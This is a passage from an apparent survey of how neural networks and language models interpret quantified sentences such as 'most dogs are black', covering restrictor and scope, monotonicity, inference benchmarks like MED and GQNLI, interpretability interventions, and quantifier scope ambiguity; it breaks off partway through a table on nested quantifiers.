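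Swapping restrictor and scope changes the truth value of "every dog is black" when the scene contains dogs that are not black or black animals that are not dogs, but not both. The first scene contains both, so "every dog is black" and "every black animal is a dog" are both false, and the swap goes undetected. If the four black cats were white, the second sentence would be true and the first still false. With "most", the swap changes the truth value when the black dogs outnumber one of these two groups but not the other. In the first scene, the three black dogs outnumber the two other dogs but not the four black cats, so "most dogs are black" is true and "most black animals are dogs" is false. Across the 60 arrangements, the swap changes the answer for "every" in 14 and for "most" in 21.

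Some tests leave out the extra objects that these comparisons need. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) ask models, for example, whether all the cubes in an image are blue when the image contains only cubes. The restrictor then covers every object in the scene, so a system that doesn't use the noun still gets the answer right, and a correct answer does not show that a model can pick out a restrictor. This does little harm to their study, which uses the questions as a preliminary check before testing how models extend a new property from "all bears" or "some bears" to a single bear.

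### Correct answers, new combinations and systematicity

Composition is a claim about how an answer depends on the parts of the sentence. It is easy to confuse with two other abilities.

Unseen-combination generalisation is the ability to handle familiar words in a pairing that did not occur in training. Sorodoc, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *Pay attention to those sets! Learning quantification from images*, tested for it with training data that included "dog" and "black" but not the pair "black dog", which appeared only in the test.

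Systematicity is a connection between abilities. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They inferred that thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange, and doubted that neural networks without such structure could do the same. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, recommend a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994, which grades systematicity by what the training data contained:

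- Weak systematicity covers new combinations in which each word keeps a grammatical position that it had somewhere in training.
- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses.
- Strong systematicity also covers words in positions that they never had in training.

A model trained on "dogs" only in sentences such as "some pets are dogs" would need strong systematicity to evaluate "most dogs are black".

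A system can have both abilities and still relate the sets wrongly. For example, a system might always interpret "most A are B" as "most B are A". It would do this as reliably for new pairs of words as for old ones, and as reliably for "most pets are dogs" as for "most dogs are pets". It would even be compositional in the strict sense, because the parts and their arrangement would determine the meaning it gave each sentence, but those meanings would be wrong for English. In contrast, a stored list of the right answers to a test would score perfectly on that test but fail on new pairs. Testers therefore need balanced items to check that the relation is right and withheld combinations to check that it extends to new cases.

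Even both together may not be enough, according to Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They studied a training method that Lake and Baroni offered as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The method trains a network on many small invented languages. The network must then use 14 examples from a new language to translate other expressions in that language into sequences of colours. A Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, translated 95.2 per cent of new expressions correctly.

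Willkomm and colleagues then gave the network examples of two rules, one that reversed the order of its parts and one that preserved it, and tested it on a chain of three steps (reverse, preserve, reverse). It got none of these chains right, and about four-fifths of its answers matched what three reversals would produce. When they posed the inner and outer parts as separate questions, it got both right in 98.8 per cent of cases. On the opposite chain (preserve, reverse, preserve), it got 2.6 per cent right, although it answered both parts correctly every time when they were posed separately.

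The same network got 95 per cent correct when a rule combined familiar components in a new way, compared with 96 per cent for familiar rules. Accuracy was usually much lower when a rule broke a pattern that had held throughout training, such as the position of its symbol, even though the examples demonstrated the rule just as often. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network fits new symbols into familiar patterns and does not learn the rules. *Disassociating performance from compositional feature learning* (2025) makes the related argument that a network can succeed on apparently new cases because it has learned the distribution from which the task draws them.

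To compose a sentence as simple as "most dogs are black", a model only has to fit new sets into a familiar pattern. A restrictor with parts of its own, as in "most dogs that chased no cats are black", would test whether the model can do more than that. A tester could ask which dogs chased no cats, then whether most animals on that list are black, and finally whether most dogs that chased no cats are black. If the model answered the first two questions correctly but got the last one wrong, the failure would be in combining the parts.

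The networks in this experiment were small and specially trained, so large language models might not fail in the same way. Willkomm and colleagues also note that nobody knows how people would do on these chains, which matters because researchers disagree about how far networks fall short of people. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) denies that networks have human-like systematicity. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) still finds a gap but calls it "smaller than ever before", and adds that people often depart from strict rules too. It lists linking objects to their properties among the remaining weaknesses. The 14-animal scene requires this, since a system has to track which black things are dogs.

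### Right and wrong answers for the wrong reasons

A model can get right answers from associations between words, without composing their meanings. In the photographs that Sorodoc and colleagues used, some pairs of noun and adjective nearly always went with the same quantifier. A network that received only the two words chose the right one of five quantifiers 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. None of the networks that also received the pictures did better than the words-only network. When the researchers withheld the test pairs from training, the words-only network's score fell to 36.8 per cent.

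Kuhnle and Copestake (2017), in *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing*, compare such results to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unconscious cues. To avoid this problem, they generate random scenes of coloured shapes with captions such as "at least half the triangles are red", so that a model can infer as little as possible about the answer from the words alone. They consider success on such data necessary but not sufficient for genuine language understanding.

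Poor perception can have the opposite effect, making a system that composes correctly look as if it does not. In the first 14-animal scene, a model that mistakes one black dog for a cat is left with two black dogs and two dogs of other colours. It should then reject "most dogs are black", even if it interprets "most" correctly.

Testers can check perception separately, but they need to design that check as carefully as the main test. Padmanabhan and colleagues showed models five photographs from each of 1,222 categories. For each photograph they asked one question with the answer "yes" and three with the answer "no". One model, LLaVA-1.5, answered all five "yes" questions correctly in 97.5 per cent of the categories, but it answered all 20 questions correctly in only 15 per cent. It often answered "yes" when asked about similar things that were not in the picture.

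Another control is to make perception trivial. Sorodoc and colleagues replaced their collages of photographs with white dots for the objects in both the restrictor and the scope, and black dots for the rest of the restrictor. A simple network then chose the right quantifier 96 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent for the best network on the collages. They infer that the comparison is easy to learn and that recognising objects and properties is the hard part. However, every dot belonged to the restrictor, so the network also no longer had to pick the restrictor out from other objects. Dots in several shapes, or a written list of the animals and their colours, would have removed the problem of recognition while still requiring the network to select the restrictor.

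The answer format can also hide a model's ability. Vegner and colleagues describe a test in which models had to translate sentences into logical formulas. When researchers revised the test by rewriting the formulas without changing their meaning, the same models did much better on new sentence structures.

The main alternative explanations of a score, and the controls for them, are:

| Alternative explanation | Control |
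|---|---|
| The model swaps restrictor and scope | Scenes in which the swap changes the answer for "every" or "most" |
| It ignores the noun | Enough black things that are not dogs to change the answer |
| It compares the black dogs with the whole scene | True sentences whose restrictor is a small part of the scene |
| It favours one answer | Equal numbers of true and false items |
| It relies on word associations | Random scenes for each pair of words, and a comparison with a system that gets only the words |
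| It repeats pairs from its training data | Withheld pairs or invented nouns |
| It misidentifies objects or colours | Separate questions about each object, and the same scene described in words |
| It has trouble with the format | Several wordings and ways of answering |

Withheld pairs work only if testers know what the training data contained. Vegner and colleagues point out that testers usually don't know this for large pretrained models. Newly generated scenes are a partial substitute, since remembering a sentence does not help if its truth depends on a scene that did not exist during training.

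### What answers alone cannot settle

A model that passed all these controls would answer as the definition of "most" requires, but several procedures produce those answers. The model might count the black dogs and the other dogs and compare the totals, pair each black dog with one that is not black, or estimate the proportion of dogs that are black. Vegner and colleagues stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about internal representations, and that behaviour is evidence about these only if the task requires them. In their example from animal research, psychologists tested whether animals grasped "same" and "different" by having them match pairs of shapes, but other researchers later showed that some animals were responding only to how varied the shapes were.

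Failure is ambiguous too, because a model may represent both sets correctly and lose the information at a later stage of processing. Willkomm and colleagues still treat failure as decisive against the method they studied. This is consistent, because they were testing the claim that such training produces systematic behaviour, and wrong answers are enough to refute that claim. They agree that right answers could not establish composition. To establish it, they would require researchers to recover the rules from the network's internal computations.

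Controlled tests are good evidence that a model's answers depend on the determiner and the two sets in the right way. This is also most of what everyday evidence shows about other people, and some linguists doubt that speakers mentally represent both sets. To support a claim about the steps inside the model, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Reading information out of the model is not enough, because it can contain information that it doesn't use.

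Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, did this for a task that resembles picking out a restrictor. They asked the language model Llama-70B to find, say, the fruit in a list, and recorded the activity of certain attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. They then gave the model a different list with a request for a vehicle, and replaced those heads' activity with the recording from the fruit task. In 86 per cent of trials, the model picked the item from the new list that matched the old request. The heads also worked for professions, and recordings transferred between languages, but the method almost never worked for finding rhymes. It also worked poorly when the question came before the list, when the model seems to mark each item as a match or not as it processes the list.

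The experiment is good evidence that the model has a reusable way of selecting the members of a category. It does not show that the model then compares the selected items as "most" requires. A similar experiment could test that with the first 14-animal scene. Replacing the internal representation of "dogs" in "most dogs are black" with that of "cats" should change the answer from "true" to "false", since only four of the nine cats are black. Swapping the representations of "dogs" and "black animals" should also change it to "false". With "some" in place of "most", neither change should affect the answer.

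### Vector models with quantifiers built in

Some theorists have taken the opposite approach and designed models that cannot fail to compose. They start from distributional semantics, which represents a word by a vector, a list of numbers that records the contexts in which the word occurs. Categorical compositional distributional semantics adds a rule that determines from the grammar of a sentence how to combine the vectors. Hedges and Sadrzadeh (2016), in *A Generalised Quantifier Theory of Natural Language in Categorical Compositional Distributional Semantics*, extend this approach to determiners. In its simplest version, which uses sets, the computation for "most dogs are black" is:

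1. Make two copies of the set of dogs.
2. Apply "most" to one copy, which gives all the sets that contain more than half of the dogs.
3. Intersect the other copy with the set of black things, which leaves the three black dogs.
4. Check whether that set is among those from step 2. It is, so the sentence is true.

Hedges and Sadrzadeh prove that this procedure gives the same truth values as Barwise and Cooper's theory. They then translate the procedure into vectors, with one dimension for each subset of the domain. For 14 animals that means 16,384 dimensions, and each further animal doubles the number. *Fuzzy Generalised Quantifiers for Natural Language in Categorical Compositional Distributional Semantics* (Dostál, Sadrzadeh and Wijnholds, 2021) avoids this growth by using fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership.

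The guarantee covers how the model combines meanings, but not whether the meanings are right. As printed, Hedges and Sadrzadeh's definition of "most" requires a set to contain most of the whole domain, not most of the noun's set. Applied to the result of step 3, it compares the three black dogs with all 14 animals, which is the last shortcut in the table of scenes. This is probably a slip, since Dostál and colleagues define such determiners by the noun's set, but the grammar would combine the faulty definition with other meanings in the same way as a correct one. Sadrzadeh (2016), in *Quantifier Scope in Categorical Compositional Distributional Semantics*, acknowledges that the method depends on good word meanings from elsewhere and that function words need special treatment.

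Hedges and Sadrzadeh also suggest taking the numbers from text. In their invented example, "all" links the feature {cats, kittens} to the feature {miaow, purr} with a weight of 0.7, because the words often occur together. But such a weight measures how people write about cats, not how many cats in a given scene miaow, so it would bring back the word associations that testers try to exclude. Both they and Dostál and colleagues left experiments on real data for later.

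Functional distributional semantics represents a word as a function that gives the probability that the word is true of an individual. Emerson (2020), in *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them*, defines determiners by the probability that the scope is true of an individual, given that the restrictor is. This probability must be above 0 for "some", above one half for "most", 1 for "every", and 0 for "no". For an animal picked at random from the first 14-animal scene, the probability that it is black, given that it is a dog, is 3/5. The three shortcuts correspond to the probabilities that it is a dog given that it is black (3/7), that it is black (7/14), and that it is a black dog (3/14).

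An earlier version of this theory had a problem with neural networks because their estimates in this framework are never exactly 0 or 1. "Everything is red" would therefore always be false and "something is red" always true, whatever the things looked like. Emerson solves this by treating a vague word as a range of precise meanings, each with its own probability. If the domain contains a single object and the meanings on which "red" applies to it have a total probability of 0.7, both sentences also have a probability of 0.7.

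These models show that vectors and probabilities can represent the meanings of determiners. But their designers supplied the separate places for restrictor and scope, which a learned model would have to develop from its training data. Emerson assumes a trained model without discussing how to train it, so the theory does not establish whether a network could learn "dog" and "black" accurately enough for its estimate of the 3/5 to fall above one half.

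## What follows from a quantified sentence, and what language models infer

In the tests described so far, the task is to determine whether a sentence is true in a given scene. Testers can also leave out the scene and ask what follows from a sentence. In natural language inference, a system is given a premise and a hypothesis and must determine whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise is true. Some tests merge "contradicts" and "neither" into "non-entailment".

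"Every dog is black" entails "every puppy is black" but not "every animal is black". "Some dog is black" entails "some animal is black" but not "some puppy is black". Both sets of examples use the same nouns and adjective, so a system must use the determiner to judge all four entailments correctly.

### Enlarging and shrinking the two sets

These patterns depend on monotonicity, which semanticists define separately for each slot. A determiner Q is:

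- upward monotone in the restrictor if Q(A, B) implies Q(A′, B) whenever A′ contains A
- downward monotone in the restrictor if Q(A, B) implies Q(A′, B) whenever A contains A′
- upward monotone in the scope if Q(A, B) implies Q(A, B′) whenever B′ contains B
- downward monotone in the scope if Q(A, B) implies Q(A, B′) whenever B contains B′

In the table, n is 1 or more.

| Determiner | Restrictor | Scope |
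|---|---|---|
| every | downward | upward |
| some | upward | upward |
| no | downward | downward |
| most | neither | upward |
| at least n | upward | upward |
| at most n | downward | downward |
| exactly n | neither | neither |

"Every" supports inferences from a set to its subsets in the restrictor, and from a set to its supersets in the scope. "Every dog is black" is true when no dog lies outside the set of black things, so it entails "every puppy is black" and "every dog is black or brown". It does not entail "every animal is black" or "every dog is black and fluffy", because enlarging the restrictor or shrinking the scope can leave some member of the restrictor outside the scope.

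For "most", take the five dogs again, three of them black, so that "most dogs are black" is true. If the scope grows, dogs can only move from the non-black group to the black group, so the black dogs stay in the majority. "Most" is therefore upward in the scope. Now change the restrictor:

- Add one white cat, so that the restrictor is the set of pets. Three pets are black and three are not, so "most pets are black" is false, and "most" is not upward in the restrictor.
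- Remove one black dog, so that the restrictor is the set of puppies. Two puppies are black and two are not, so "most puppies are black" is false, and "most" is not downward in the restrictor either.

The other five determiners in the table have the same entry in both columns. They are intersective, so the restrictor and scope behave alike, and this kind of test can't reveal whether a model has swapped them either. With "every", a model that swapped them would get the direction wrong in both slots.

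Negation reverses the direction of entailment, and so does the "if" clause of a conditional. "If every puppy is black, the breeder is happy" entails "if every dog is black, the breeder is happy", although "every" on its own allows only the step from dogs to puppies. To find the direction at a given word, a system has to work out which expressions apply to it and how many of them reverse direction. *Cognitive Thermometers* addresses a separate question, whether monotone meanings are easier to learn.

 

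The first experiment described in *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) contrasts the monotone quantifiers "at least 4" and "at most 3" with the non-monotone quantifier "at least 6 or at most 2".

### Where "ever" can stand

The difference between the two slots of "every" also affects which sentences sound grammatical. English speakers accept "ever" in the restrictor, as in "every dog that has ever bitten a postman wears a muzzle", but not in the scope, as in "every dog has ever bitten a postman". They accept it in both positions with "no" and in neither with "some".

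Linguists call "ever", "any" and "at all" negative polarity items. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) says that, to a good approximation, speakers accept them in downward environments. The restrictor of "every" is downward and its scope is upward, so "ever" fits only in the restrictor. People's judgements about which inferences an environment allows also predict whether they accept such words there, so the connection seems to be psychologically real. The rule has exceptions, though. Many speakers accept "most dogs that have ever bitten a postman wear muzzles", although the restrictor of "most" is not downward.

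This gives testers a second way to check the same distinction, without asking for any inference. A language model should assign "ever" a higher probability in the restrictor of "every" than in its scope. But a model could learn this from common word sequences such as "everyone who has ever", without grouping environments by their logic.

In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) looked for such a grouping. They trained small programs, called diagnostic classifiers, to detect monotonicity from a language model's internal activity. They then linked the classifiers to the model's judgements about polarity items, and repeated the experiments on models trained on filtered text. They conclude that the models use monotonicity to judge where polarity items belong.

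### FraCaS, HELP and MED

FraCaS, an early inference test, is named after a 1990s project, the Framework for Computational Semantics. It has 346 problems, each with one to five premises and a question to answer with "yes", "no" or "don't know". AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), in a survey of diagnostic datasets, report that the project evaluated no systems. MacCartney and Manning first used part of the collection in 2009, after the questions had been converted into statements.

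The FraCaS section on quantifiers contains 80 problems. A typical one is to decide whether "at most ten commissioners spend time at home" entails the same sentence about female commissioners. It does, because "at most ten" is downward entailing in its restrictor.

FraCaS is too small to train a neural network. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *HELP*, therefore generated about 36,000 training pairs automatically:

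1. They took sentences with known grammatical structure and located words such as "every", "no" and "if".
2. They worked out the direction at each position, including reversals.
3. They replaced a word with a more general or more specific one, or deleted a modifier.
4. They labelled the pair according to the direction, then swapped premise and hypothesis to make another pair.

The method guarantees logical labels but not good English. Of 500 pairs that they checked by hand, 146 were unnatural.

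*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test set, the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED). Crowd workers produced 4,068 of its 5,382 pairs by rewriting part of a sentence. The rest came from linguistics publications and earlier tests, including FraCaS.

The table gives the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers trained it on MultiNLI, a large general collection of inference pairs, with and without HELP.

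| Test | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and HELP |
|---|---|---|
| FraCaS, quantifier section | 65.0% | 68.8% |
| MED, upward | 82.7% | 76.0% |
| MED, downward | 22.8% | 70.3% |
| MED, neither direction | 52.7% | 59.9% |
| MED, all | 44.7% | 71.6% |

BERT's 22.8 per cent accuracy on downward inferences in MED is far worse than guessing, since MED has only two possible answers. BERT usually gave the answer that would have been right in an upward environment. Its MultiNLI training data contain only 77 downward inferences, so it had few examples from which to learn the difference.

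BERT's errors suggest that it uses a shortcut, labelling a hypothesis as entailed if it is shorter than the premise. In upward environments, adding an "or" phrase is valid, so "every man sang" entails "every man sang or danced". BERT got only 4.2 per cent of the upward problems with "or" right. It got 80.4 per cent right in downward environments, where dropping an "or" phrase is valid.

Adding HELP to the training data greatly improved BERT's accuracy on downward problems, but BERT probably did not learn to work out direction from structure. "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "every cook who is not a man ran", because "not" reverses the direction that the restrictor of "every" had already reversed. On problems with such double reversals, accuracy fell from 74.2 to 28.7 per cent. More than half of HELP's examples are downward, and BERT seems to have learned to expect a downward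 inference whenever a reversing word appeared. When the researchers trained BERT on examples of only one direction, it improved in that direction and got worse in the other.

MED reports scores by direction, without separating the restrictor from the scope. Its downward scores also cover problems with negation, conditionals and verbs such as "deny", so we cannot tell from them whether BERT confused the restrictor of "every" with its scope.

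### GQNLI

*Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard, 2022) found quantifiers in about a tenth of the hypotheses in common inference tests. Models did slightly worse on these items. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 85.5 per cent on them and 87.3 per cent overall.

They then built a harder test, GQNLI, with 30 premises and 300 hypotheses. They wrote 100 pairs by hand, choosing ones that RoBERTa classified wrongly or with low confidence, and made the rest by replacing words such as "dogs" with "cats". One premise describes six children, two thirds of them in red tops and one third in green. It contradicts the hypothesis that between 80 and 90 per cent of the children do not wear red tops.

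The best model, a version of DeBERTa, scored 48 per cent, where guessing would give about 33. It scored 81.5 per cent on items with "some", 54.9 per cent with "all", 66.7 per cent with "most" and 33.3 per cent with "less than" a number. "Most" occurs only 18 times, so its score is a rough estimate. Another version of DeBERTa correctly labelled the example about the children's tops as a contradiction, but not when the colours were beige and cyan, although the change of colours should make no difference.

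Because Cui and colleagues selected items that were hard for RoBERTa, the low scores exaggerate how often such models failed on quantifiers in general. Many items also combine quantifiers with negation or require recognising that one group is part of another, so a wrong answer need not come from misinterpreting the determiner.

### SyGNS: adding a modifier to the restrictor

*SyGNS* (Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, 2021) avoids some of this ambiguity by training networks to translate a single English sentence into a logical formula that represents its meaning. The networks were of two kinds, a Transformer and a GRU, which is an older design that reads a sentence word by word. Neither had any earlier training on text.

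In one experiment, the training data contained many determiners in sentences without modifiers, such as "every tiger ran", but modifiers only with "one", as in "one small tiger ran". The test combined modifiers with the other determiners, as in "every small tiger ran". On Hadley's scale, this generalisation requires only weak systematicity.

| Determiner in the test sentence | GRU | Transformer |
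|---|---|---|
| "one" or "a" | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| "two" or "three" | 7.6% | 18.1% |
| "every" or "all" | 3.1% | 8.3% |

In these figures, a formula counts as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly. When the training data included modifiers with "one", "two" and "every", the Transformer scored 99.9 per cent or more on "a", "three" and "all". It could extend a pattern from "every" to "all" but not from "one" to "every".

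The form of the formula also affected accuracy. In another experiment, where modifiers appeared in training only with "two", the Transformer got none of the first-order formulas for "every" and "all" right, but 90.9 per cent of the formulas in a notation without variables. "All small cats" and "two small cats" have the same form in that notation but need different connectives in first-order logic.

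SyGNS also allows a partial comparison of restrictor and scope. An adjective before the subject noun belongs to the restrictor, while an adverb or a verb added with "and" or "or" at the end of the sentence belongs to the scope. When the training data paired modifiers only with "one", the Transformer correctly translated 26.8 per cent of sentences with adjectives, 36.2 per cent with adverbs and 54.3 per cent with added verbs. Yanaka and colleagues point out that an adjective also separates the determiner from its noun, so word position may explain the difference.

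The GRU and the Transformer made different errors on "every wild cat escaped and ran". The GRU left out "wild". The Transformer moved it across the arrow, from the restrictor into the scope, so its formula meant "every cat is wild, escaped and ran".

Yanaka and colleagues also checked whether each word in the formulas had the right direction. For sentences with "every" and "all", the Transformer scored 94.9 per cent on upward words and 73.4 per cent on downward ones, and the GRU scored 90.9 and 40.7 per cent. Downward words include negated predicates as well as words in the restrictor. But both networks scored 100 per cent on downward words in sentences with "one" and "a", whose restrictors are upward, so the restrictor is the more likely source of the errors.

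### Intervening on the input and inside the network

Scores on these tests don't show whether a model uses monotonicity or something correlated with it. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, used classifiers to look for monotonicity in networks' internal activity. They found little of it in popular models with high benchmark scores, and more in models with additional training on monotonicity inferences. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) describes a way to make that training more demanding by dividing HELP so that no sentence frame appears in both the training and test data. This prevents a model from relying on its memory of each frame's direction.

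A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so researchers also intervene. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, changed one part of the input at a time. Their items put two related terms into the same frame, as in "I do not have any sugar" and "I do not have any brown sugar". They made four kinds of change:

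| What they changed | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| The frame, to one with a different direction | Yes |
| The frame, to one with the same direction | No |
| The two terms, to a pair related differently | Yes |
| The two terms, to a pair related in the same way | No |

A model that reasons correctly always changes its answer in the first and third rows and never in the others. Models with similar benchmark scores behaved very differently on this measure. The results also supported earlier suspicions that such models favour upward frames and ignore negation.

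These changes show which features of the input affect the answer, but not how the network combines them. To study that, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses MQNLI, a set of artificial sentence pairs with two quantifiers in each sentence.

An algorithm computes the right label for each pair step by step. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tests whether a network contains counterparts of those steps.

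In one pair, the premise is that every baker happily eats some stale bread, and the hypothesis has "bread" in place of "stale bread". One step of the algorithm determines how "stale bread" relates to "bread". As in the list-filtering experiment on Llama-70B, the researchers copy the activity that might hold this relation into the model's processing of a different pair and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

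BERT reached about 90 per cent accuracy on MQNLI after training on it. But *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the interventions showed BERT represented the relations between matching phrases only partially. To remedy this, the paper proposes training the network on the interventions themselves, so that it learns to change its answer as the algorithm requires.

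*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) reports similarly mixed results on negation. In its generalisation test, the substituted words differ between training ("person", "instrument" and "food") and testing ("dog", "building" and "ball"). To pass, a model must apply what it has learned about negation to word pairs it has not seen negated in training.

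### Models of 2025 and 2026

The networks in these studies are much weaker than current language models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer results are less specific. *COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 23 French tasks, including translations of FraCaS and GQNLI. GPT-5-mini had the highest overall score, 70.12 out of 100. That score averages the quantifier tests with tasks such as judging film reviews and defining Quebec idioms, so it is weak evidence about quantifiers. The French GQNLI test has only 30 pairs, so a single answer changes a model's score on it by more than three points.

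*A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) tests models on syllogisms, arguments whose premises and conclusion contain words such as "all", "some" and "no". Nine of the models are diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one word after another. The largest of these, SDAR-30B-A3B, scored at least 99 per cent on one measure of accuracy and about 63 per cent on another, in both English and Chinese.

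We would expect this gap if one measure applies traditional logic and the other applies modern logic. Traditional logic assumes that every restrictor has members, and it accepts 24 forms of syllogism. Modern logic accepts 15 of these, or 62.5 per cent. A model that reasoned as Aristotle did would get scores like these, but so would a model that called every argument valid, if the test used only those 24 forms.

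### Can the labels be trusted?

A model's score on an inference test means little if the test's labels are unreliable. Many tests take their labels from crowd workers, a practice that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes as "entailment by democracy". These labels record what people think follows, so a model can match them by repeating common mistakes.

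If people find downward inferences confusing, labels for sentences with words such as "every" and "no" might be less reliable. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) examined 3,113 items with 100 labels each. A program sorted the hypotheses into 2,558 that were purely upward and 555 that contained a downward or non-monotone expression. People disagreed somewhat more about the second group, but the grouping explained less than 4 per cent of the variation between items. Choi also calculated that the program's errors could account for most of the difference if they fell mostly on items with unusually high or low disagreement.

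The items came from a collection that contained only cases where just three of the original five annotators had agreed. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026), Choi repeated the analysis on the larger sets those cases came from, and the difference did not reappear. Annotators agreed very slightly more about the hypotheses that were not purely upward, but the gap was well below the threshold Choi had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

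This is good evidence that sentences with such words do not generally have noisier labels, but weaker evidence about downward inferences themselves, because the program only checked whether the hypothesis contained a relevant expression. It counted "Las Vegas was billed as a fun destination for all ages" as downward because of "all", although the inference did not depend on replacing "ages" with a narrower term.

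MED offers a more direct check, since the right answer to each of its problems depends on direction. Yanaka and colleagues had three workers judge each of 15,339 new pairs and compared their answers with the logical label. All three matched it for only 22 per cent of the pairs, and none did for 24 per cent. Workers could also call a pair unnatural, so not every mismatch was a mistake in logic. All three matched the label for 28 per cent of the downward pairs but only 15 per cent of the upward ones, so downward inferences were not the main problem. The researchers built the crowdsourced part of MED from the pairs with full agreement, so its labels are more trustworthy than one would expect from these figures, but its problems are not a typical sample of what people find natural to infer.

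Some labels depend on which theory of a word one accepts. Choi checked the program's classification of 200 hypotheses by hand and disagreed with 25 of its decisions. About ten of these involved words such as "only" and "many", whose monotonicity semanticists dispute. MED treats "many" as upward in both slots, while Choi's program treats it as non-monotone.

"Few" raises the same problem. MED treats it as downward in both slots, so "few dogs are black" should entail "few puppies are black". Cui and colleagues define "few" as "less than half", so few dogs are black if two out of five are. But if three of those five dogs are puppies, including both black ones, then most of the puppies are black and the inference fails.

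This matters for MED because 148 of the 394 problems that every model got wrong were downward problems with "few". The models' answer may be defensible when such a problem narrows the restrictor, but both definitions support the label when it narrows the scope. In Yanaka and colleagues' example, which narrows the scope, if few of the books had typical or marginal readers, then few of them had typical readers. BERT also gave the same answers when the researchers replaced "few" with "a few", although this change reverses the direction on either definition.

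## Sentences with two quantifiers

A sentence with two determiners has two restrictors and two scopes. In "every child climbed a tree", the restrictor of "every" is the set of children and the restrictor of "a" is the set of trees. The scopes are harder to identify because they depend on which determiner takes effect first, which is called their relative scope.

### Deriving the two readings

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal are the only children, and each climbed a different one of three trees. "A" here means the same as "some".

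The surface reading follows the order of the words and puts "every" on the outside:

1. For each individual, ask whether a tree is among the things he or she climbed.
2. Collect those for whom the answer is "yes". This gives {Ann, Ben, Cal}, which is the scope of "every".
3. Check whether this set contains all the children. It does, so the sentence is true.

The inverse reading puts "a" on the outside:

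1. For each thing, ask whether every child climbed it.
2. Collect the things for which the answer is "yes". No tree had more than one climber, so the set is empty. It is the scope of "a".
3. Check whether this set contains a tree. It does not, so the sentence is false.

As relations between sets, the readings are:

- Surface: every(children, {x : some(trees, {y : x climbed y})})
- Inverse: some(trees, {y : every(children, {x : x climbed y})})

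The two readings have the same restrictors and differ only in their scopes, because in each reading the inner clause defines the scope of the outer determiner.

If all three children climbed tree 1, both readings would be true. No situation makes only the inverse reading true, because if there is one tree that every child climbed, then every child climbed a tree. But "A child climbed every tree" can be true on its inverse reading alone. Its surface reading requires a single child who climbed all the trees, while its inverse reading requires only that each tree was climbed by at least one child. When each child climbs a different tree, only the inverse reading is true. Sentences with "a … every" are therefore more useful than those with "every … a" for testing whether someone can understand the inverse reading.

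The inverse reading is also a puzzle for compositionality. English grammar groups "climbed a tree" together, and working outwards from that group gives the surface reading. If the words and their structure determine the meaning, a sentence with two meanings needs either two structures or more than one way to evaluate a single structure. The survey *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* describes an approach from the 1970s that derived relative scope from the visible structure alone and could not account for the two readings of "in this office somebody speaks every official language of the UNO". Many linguists now assume that the object moves to the front before interpretation, without changing the spoken word order. *Delimited continuations in natural language* instead treats quantifiers like instructions in a programming language. It allows more than one order of evaluation, because strict left-to-right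 evaluation gives only the surface reading of "some student liked every course".

### A quantifier inside the restrictor

A determiner can also help to define another determiner's restrictor. Suppose that Ann owns the dog Rex, Ben owns the dog Fido, and Ann is happy but Ben is not. "Every owner of a dog is happy" again has two readings:

- every({x : some(dogs, {y : x owns y})}, happy). The restrictor is the set of people who own a dog, {Ann, Ben}. Ben is not happy, so the sentence is false.
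- some(dogs, {y : every({x : x owns y}, happy)}). There is a dog whose owners are all happy, namely Rex, so the sentence is true.

Putting "a" on the outside made the claim stronger with "a tree", but here it makes the claim weaker because "every" is downward monotone in its restrictor. If all owners of dogs are happy, all owners of the dog Rex are happy. A system that had learned only that the outer "a" gives the stronger reading would get this sentence wrong.

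### Why nesting is harder

In "most dogs are black", the noun and the adjective name the two sets, but in "every child climbed a tree", no single word names the set of those who climbed a tree. The system has to work out that set first and then use it as the scope of "every".

"Most children climbed most trees" shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the children climbed these trees:

| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Trees climbed |
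|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Ann | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Ben | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Cal | no | no | no | 0 |
| Children who climbed it | 1 | 2 | 1 | |

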